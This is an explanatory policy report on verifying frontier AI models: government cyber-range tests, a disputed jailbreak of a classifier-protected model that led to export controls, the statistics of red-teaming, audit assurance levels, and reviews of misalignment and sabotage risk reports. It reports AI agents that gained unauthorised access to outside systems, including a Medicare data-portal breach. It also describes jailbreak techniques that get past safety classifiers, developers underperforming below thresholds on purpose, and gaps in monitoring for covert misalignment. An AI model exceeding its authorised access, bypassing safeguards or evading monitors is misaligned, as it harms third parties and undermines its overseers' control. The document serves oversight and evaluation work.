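Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly on simulated machines. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

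AISI had also meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines first and work inwards, but a misconfigured router let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. This meant they could immediately reach protected services and the servers that manage accounts. They still had no login, but AISI accepts that they began from "a position of assumed compromise". The next version of the range will fix this error and have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

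Other conditions may have held the scores down. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and wants people to read them as "a floor, not a ceiling". Zero Energy also lacked the forgotten old machines and careless users found in real networks. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that it may be more secure than many live company networks.

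### What the runs verified

The runs verify only that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over the research section of a small, well-secured, unmonitored Windows network without human help when the model's safeguards are off and it starts from a foothold that the designers had not intended. A typical run costs a few hundred dollars at most.

AISI's results do not show that the model can get into such a network from the internet, because the router error let it skip that part. AISI also did not test whether the public version, with its safeguards on, would carry out the attack for a customer. Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Separate evidence suggests that the lack of a security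 team in the test matters. Irregular, a private testing company, measured skill at evasion and found almost no progress between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but it beat AISI's hardened network in every run it finished. Both findings can be right, because the targets and methods differed. But a government that saw only the failures in Irregular's tests, and took them as a limit on the model's abilities, would have underestimated it.

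The result also bears on OpenAI's claim that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. At first OpenAI said only that it could not rule out this level for Astra. In September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached it, according to *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026). AISI concluded that its own findings support the rating for both Astra models, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (News,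 2026).

Zero Energy is one simulated network, so it cannot show that a model can break many real-world systems. It comes much closer to meeting the second definition, since the models received only a goal and invented their own methods. However, the models did not carry out the attack from start to finish, because they began partway in, and the target was less hardened than AISI had planned. AISI's findings therefore support the claim that the models meet the second definition, but do not prove it.

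A developer that rates its own model "Critical" is admitting a danger, so a government has more reason to check a lower rating, such as the "High" that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below "Critical". Sol's failures on Zero Energy are consistent with that rating, but they are weak evidence of what Sol could do with better tools or a larger budget.

### Testing a Chinese model

The NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Haigh bases this on AISI's estimate that these models trail the frontier by four to six months.

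In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. They disabled the safeguards on the American models used for comparison, to measure those models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model is given a flaw and must turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it completes. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills, scored 24%. The final stage is to run any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. Kimi K3 never reached it, but the best models did for an average of 20 of the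 41 flaws.

The other test was The Last Ones, with ten attempts and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once.

That single success establishes more than the nine failures do, because it shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network if someone gives it initial access. Its success rate is much less certain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

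CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into one scale, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points below it would solve about 9% of them. Kimi K3's position on the scale is uncertain because CAISI estimated it from only one benchmark, ExploitBench, due to limits on how the testers could run the model. CAISI calls the whole assessment preliminary.

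Estimates of China's lag depend on which abilities are tested. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI put the same model about eight months behind the American frontier across a broader set of abilities, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A government planning its defences against hackers should use AISI's shorter estimate.

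A government testing a rival's product also has an interest in the result. NIST released an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That interest does not make the numbers wrong, and anyone who doubts the ExploitBench scores can rerun the benchmark, which is public.

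### Biology

For biological weapons, testers have to measure something well short of the actual harm. They can ask the model questions about laboratory work and compare its answers with those of scientists. Or they can run an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help and others without it.

AISI has reported results of both kinds. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises its 2025 findings that models outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The laboratory finding is more directly relevant to the threat, because someone can know what a procedure requires and still lack the skill to carry it out. But success at a harmless task does not show that a novice could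 obtain a dangerous pathogen, grow it and spread it.

Uplift studies also need many people. In a hypothetical study, 8 of 20 volunteers succeed with the model and 3 of 20 succeed without it. The difference is 25 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 27 points, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference. With 100 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the margin shrinks to about 12 points, which is too small to include zero effect. Researchers can repeat a cyber range run overnight for a few hundred dollars, but each additional volunteer in an uplift study needs laboratory time and supervision.

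A low score in biology may not last either. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models, which are specialised AI tools for biology. Some developers leave dangerous data out of the training set so that these models never learn it. AISI found that this works and does little damage to the models' other abilities, but that further training by someone else may undo it. A test of the original weights would then miss what the altered model can do. A second study examined whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection.

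### American testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It sets out a procedure for early testing of American models and gives officials 60 days to create two things.

One is a classified benchmarking process for advanced hacking ability. It must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are above the threshold after consulting other officials.

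The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. The 30 days run up to this first limited release, which may come well before the public one. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

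The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the framework in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) as voluntary in form but significant for the institutions it builds, and as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. However, the benchmark covers only hacking, so the framework would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

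Thirty days is enough time to run an existing test but not to design a new one. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed would take about eight days, even one after another, but AISI needed five months to build that range. A large uplift study would probably not fit in thirty days either. To use the time well, an agency must have its tests, staff and equipment ready before the model arrives.

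### Should the tests be secret?

The main argument for keeping tests secret is that public tests become less useful over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that uses OpenAI's figures, reports a score of 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, but models also learn from public accounts of old flaws, and when they do, a high score partly measures memory.

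If a test is published, a developer can also train a model to score just below a threshold that would delay its release. Human attackers may learn something from a task realistic enough to measure skill at attacking critical systems.

But secrecy also hides the tester's mistakes. Outsiders know to give the Zero Energy result less weight because AISI published the router error. If the NSA made a similar error in a classified test, a developer might have its model designated as covered without learning why. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" but gives developers no enforceable right to them. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley, contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. Companies can plan around those criteria. A secret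 result is also unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already trust the agency, least of all a foreign government.

Most of the benefit of secrecy comes from hiding the individual tasks. An agency could keep those classified and still publish the threat it is testing for, the access and budget it gives the model, its scoring rules and its known errors. Experts with security clearance but no stake in the result could inspect the tasks, and the agency could publish old ones as it replaced them. AISI's account of Zero Energy shows that a government can disclose much about a test's design and faults while the range stays in use. Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide, because it would help honest companies plan but also help a dishonest company work out how far to hold back its model's performance.

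If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could record every test question. An agency that wants to reuse a secret test therefore has to run the model's weights on its own machines, or on hardware that keeps the developer from reading the questions.

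## Checking whether a model's safeguards hold

To check a model's safeguards, testers leave them on and try to get past them. A jailbreak is a technique that makes a model give help its safeguards should block, and red-teaming is the deliberate search for such weaknesses. In June 2026, a jailbreak that Amazon reported led the US government to restrict access to a commercial AI model for the first time. The government and the developer, Anthropic, disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and hardly anyone else could check.

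### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, which the company released on June 9. Anthropic lifted Mythos 5's safeguards against hacking and gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public and protected it mainly with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

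Anthropic claimed that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. It also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test, and said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a bypass within days and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest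 AI models* goes further, reporting that those five companies had helped to find the bypass.

Accounts of June 12 differ too. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), or at about 5:30 according to Axios.

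In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own staff, without a licence. He gave no basis for the restriction, according to News Times (2026), which cites a copy that Bloomberg saw. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes its use on an AI model as unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

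The government backed down in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of named organisations after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also describes a removal of the restrictions, but S&P Global (2026) calls it a partial reversal. The accounts may differ because Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

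Between the order and its removal, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. It also promised designated officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity.

### Three accounts of the finding

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's version on X the day after the order, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. The main independent account is from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had privately given her Amazon's report, and she wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The table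 combines Sacks's version with what other officials told Axios and Fox Business.

| Question | Administration | Anthropic | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a bypass? | Yes, and a grave one | At most a minor one | No, the model did ordinary defensive work |
| How general was it? | It opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos | It was narrow | The report showed nothing beyond that defensive work |
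| What did it add? | Abilities above those of any other public model | Nothing that weaker models could not do | Very little, since other models have almost all the same abilities |
| Could Anthropic repair it? | Yes, easily, but it refused | It never refused, and later built a new classifier | Not without making the model worse for defenders |

More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They said other models could produce the same results. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so their letter is better evidence about the other models than about Amazon's finding.

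Officials also had concerns that testing Fable 5 could not resolve. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the NSA was pushing for export controls before the launch, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. If the decision depended mainly on who could use Mythos, even perfect safeguards on Fable 5 might not have changed it.

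### Who could check the facts

The order's legal justification depended partly on these disputed facts. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that to defend a ban on all foreign access, the department would need to show that Fable 5's safeguards were insufficient.

**Whether there was a bypass.** Until the evening of June 12, anyone with a copy of Amazon's report could have repeated its steps on the public model, but few people had a copy. After the shutdown, only people to whom Anthropic gave access could try. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and concluded that the technique had produced a behaviour that the classifiers were set to block as a precaution, although the behaviour itself was unlikely to be dangerous. That amounts to a minor bypass. Moussouris disagrees mainly about what safeguards should block, and she thinks they should allow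 such work.

When Anthropic described the finding on June 12, it mentioned a small number of minor, previously known software flaws. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It called all of this routine defensive work, but later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block.

Someone had to try the bypass on many kinds of attack to learn how general it was. Amazon, Anthropic and the government were all able to do that before the shutdown, but only Anthropic published a conclusion, and it did not say how many tasks it had tried. Nobody has published evidence for the claim that the bypass unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities.

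AISI's earlier work is more worrying than Amazon's finding. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, AISI had extended it to longer tasks, in which the model acts step by step. Anthropic still maintained on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both can be true if AISI's method worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, so a verifier needs to know how many the developer would consider enough.

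Outsiders could most easily check what the model added beyond what other models could do, because the models needed for comparison were still available. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. It also reports that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anyone with Amazon's report could have repeated the comparison, but the government has not published one of its own.

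Anthropic's comparison covers only the examples in the report. If those flaws were easy to find, weaker models would find them whether or not the technique could also get Mythos 5 to find harder ones. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find but the other models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not described such a test.

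The administration had some reason to take even an uncertain finding seriously. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release to everyone without safeguards. As the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out, the public version would carry much of the same danger if people could easily bypass those safeguards.

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI researchers tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

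CAISI was the obvious body to answer all four questions, since its agreements with developers allow it to test models before and after release, according to NIST. When a member of Congress asked whether the export control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. In S&P Global's account of the hearing, he did not say whether CAISI had tested Amazon's technique before the letter went out. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public knows CAISI's verdict on the safeguards only from Anthropic, whose product CAISI tested.

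### One success and many failures

During the dispute, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. One successful jailbreak shows that a model doesn't meet that standard, and anyone who has the method can repeat it. Failed attempts can't prove that the model meets the standard, however many there are, because a different attempt might succeed.

Failures can still put a limit on how often a particular kind of attack succeeds. After n independent failures, the equation used for capability tests, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, gives the upper limit on the success rate p at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

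p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 failures in a row, the success rate is probably below 0.1%.

Fable 5's bug bounty involved about 100,000 attempts. According to SC Media, they produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task, but no universal one. The rule of three would put the success rate for universal jailbreaks below 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attackers learn nothing from failures, but people trying to break a safeguard learn from each refusal.

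A six-digit combination lock shows how much this matters. Someone who guesses at random has one chance in a million per try, and 3,000 failures would correctly suggest that random guessing rarely works. But if the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, a burglar who listens can find the digits one at a time and open it in at most 60 tries. The 3,000 failures are not evidence that the lock would stop that burglar.

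Government testers once built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards step by step until it was universal, as Anthropic has acknowledged. Attack methods can also improve between a test and a real attack. In January 2026 Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts against an earlier set of defences, which both AISI and CAISI had helped to test (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). A month later AISI published a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak shows how quickly a skilled team can succeed, though it does not refute Anthropic's result, because GPT-5.5 has different safeguards.

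### Claims that a test can settle

Since no developer can show that its safeguards are unbreakable, a government needs claims with limits that a test can reach.

A developer might make a claim about effort, for example that five experts, with a given budget and given knowledge of the defences, will not find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours. A team that succeeds in 50 hours refutes the claim, but a failed attempt supports it only for attackers of similar skill and resources, so a thousand hours of work by bounty hunters and a few days of work by AISI are not interchangeable. Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can detect attackers before they succeed. A verifier could check this by having testers attack the live service without warning the staff who monitor it, and recording whether the staff notice before the testers succeed.

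Developers can also claim that one model's safeguards hold better than another's. In one automated test, an attacking program had up to 400 turns and could go back to an earlier turn whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautions that the tasks were mostly simple. A verifier with the same program could rerun this test, although the percentages would change with a better attacker.

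The range of tasks a known jailbreak works on is easier to measure, and the rule of three does work here because the technique stays fixed. Anthropic has published a list of activities its classifiers should block, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply. A verifier could draw 300 tasks at random from a larger collection based on that list and try the reported technique on each. If it failed on all 300, it would probably work on less than 1% of the collection.

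The same arithmetic applies to repaired safeguards. To confirm that a new filter blocks a given attack technique more than 99% of the time, a verifier needs about 300 trials in which the attack never succeeds. Anthropic did not say how many trials its figure was based on. If a filter fails 1% of the time, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 independent tries, unless the developer notices and closes the account first.

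A claim about repair should include a deadline and a limit on false alarms, since a filter that blocks everything would pass any test of its strength. Amazon had reported its technique by June 11, and Anthropic announced the new classifier on June 30, so the repair took no more than about three weeks after the report reached Washington. At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, but it gave no new figure. A checkable promise would be to block a reported technique within a week while flagging no more than, say, 2% of a fixed set of harmless requests. Since the relaunch, Moussouris has complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding flaws, and testing against such a limit would let both sides measure how often the guardrails block harmless work.

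Governments also need to know how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. Anthropic's draft scale, which runs from 0 to 4, adds up scores for this gain, the number of tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. If the gain is zero, the whole finding scores 0. Amazon's finding would apparently score 0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

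One drawback of measuring gain is that the result depends on what other models can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered it then would have scored high, but one that finds it now scores 0, since every scanner detects it. That is sensible for one old flaw, but if all developers release more dangerous models together, the scale will rate each new jailbreak as adding little even while the total danger grows. CNAS proposes a similar scale that also considers whether a jailbreak works over long tasks or only in a single exchange. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before the government responds.

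Anthropic now refers to severity in its own claims, stating that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, the next version. This is a weaker claim than saying that none exists, but its value depends on how hard capable people looked. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic left AISI out of the testing before that release. The institute, which had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, therefore could not look for one in Fable 5.1 in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

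## Checking whether a company does what it says

Anthropic was free to leave AISI out of its testing, and even a tester who gets access mainly sees the model. Many of a developer's promises concern its own conduct, such as following its release rules, guarding its weights and reporting accidents. Evidence of whether it keeps them is in internal logs, meeting minutes and staff memories. In an audit, an independent party uses this non-public evidence to check the company's claims and practices.

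### The frontier AI audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits of the leading developers. An auditor would verify particular claims, such as how much compute a training run used. It would also judge the company's practices against the law, industry norms and the company's own policies. The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
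- unintended behaviour, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal or writes faulty code
- weak information security, which could let someone steal a model or users' data
- harmful social effects that emerge with use, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm

The auditor needs extensive access to the company's models, including versions without safeguards. It also needs records of computing power, incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff. Developers worry that this would leak trade secrets. Companies planning a merger already handle this problem with "clean teams", who read the other side's confidential files in an isolated setting and take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Software such as OpenMined's PySyft may also help. In a test with Anthropic and AISI, it used secure enclaves on NVIDIA H100 chips to protect both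 sides' information during an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

An audit goes out of date quickly, so under the proposal, things that change faster would be checked more often. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, and each new release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would monitor filters and other settings continuously. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse when they changed, although there is no agreement on how large a change would be enough.

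One of Anthropic's disclosures shows why continuous checks matter. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological dangers. Anyone who relied on the classifier during that time relied on a false claim, even if nobody at the company meant to mislead them.

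Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. An auditor's fee could not depend on its findings. Auditors should also avoid relying on one client for much of their income, but that is hard in such a small field. Other professions often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, all paying the same fee, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%.

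### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The costs below are the proposal's rough estimates, and the last column gives its forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it could conclude | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of the company's statements | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack." | Now |
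| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data, compute records, unredacted safety cases, past incidents, staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's tests are reproducible, and it followed its release rules this time | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, continuous logs, any decision or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Perhaps early 2027 |
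| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or break well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to evade them | Perhaps late 2027 |

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is important because a company that sets out to deceive an AAL-2 auditor can probably succeed. An AAL-2 audit can catch negligence, cherry-picked test results and written rules that the company doesn't follow, but a government that suspects fraud needs at least AAL-3. In January, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult and thought AAL-4 was infeasible at the time. They recommend at least an AAL-1 audit for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon.

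### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has produced the most informative check of a developer's safety claims so far. Its series of reviews began with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had revised the text in the meantime. An outside review can therefore assess what a company publishes and also change it.

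Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, covers the period from February to July. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, as "low". The previous rating was "very low". Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is likely to do little harm.
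3. Severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely".
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations is likely to do little harm.
5. Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
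8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Phrases such as "somewhat likely" are hard to refute because they have no agreed value. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the precautions would work if it were. The chance that the model is severely misaligned and the precautions would fail is then 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. Whether that is "low" depends on how much damage the model could do, and so largely on the first claim.

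In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they saw confidential material but did none of the hands-on testing that an AAL-1 audit includes.

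Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A reassuring result from a weak method is only slight evidence that a claim is true. Suppose 5% of such claims are false, and the company's methods would catch 30% of the false ones and wrongly flag 2% of the true ones. A clean result then lowers the chance that the claim is false only from 5% to about 3.6%. METR's agreement will also soon be out of date, because it depends on what the July models could not do and Anthropic keeps building stronger ones.

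Anthropic's internal report contained examples, left out of the public version, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted claims 5 and 6 too much. Six days after the review appeared, Anthropic acknowledged to investors, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies list even remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this disclosure agrees with what METR inferred from the examples.

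Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR reports that it changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments. The terms still matter for later reviews, because if a company can veto unfavourable reviews, the public sees only the ones it allows, and a favourable review is weaker evidence than it looks. A critical review published despite a veto right is more credible.

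### What deeper access added

In November METR published a second assessment, on the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage. Anthropic supplied much more information this time, including test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

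*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The scores of unreleased models made it hard to argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Outsiders who looked only at released models could still have argued this.

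However, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. The contract allowed METR to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding them from the public, but not from a second auditor with the same duty of confidentiality. Without a second auditor, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

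### Incident reports are claims too

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

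How the breach could have been revealed sooner depends on when OpenAI found out. If the company knew in June, a legal duty to tell the victim within a few days would have been enough. An evaluator with a right to report incidents, or an employee with legal protection, could also have reported the breach. If OpenAI did not know, a reporting deadline would not have helped, because the deadline runs only from when someone notices the breach. In that case, the portal's security staff would have had to detect the intrusion, or someone would have had to search the agent's records.

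A developer's count of its own incidents depends on how well it searched for them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. A partner's configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search left out some transcripts with internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling material that METR had requested, before METR had read anything. The omitted transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

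Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It used a simple scan to flag 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

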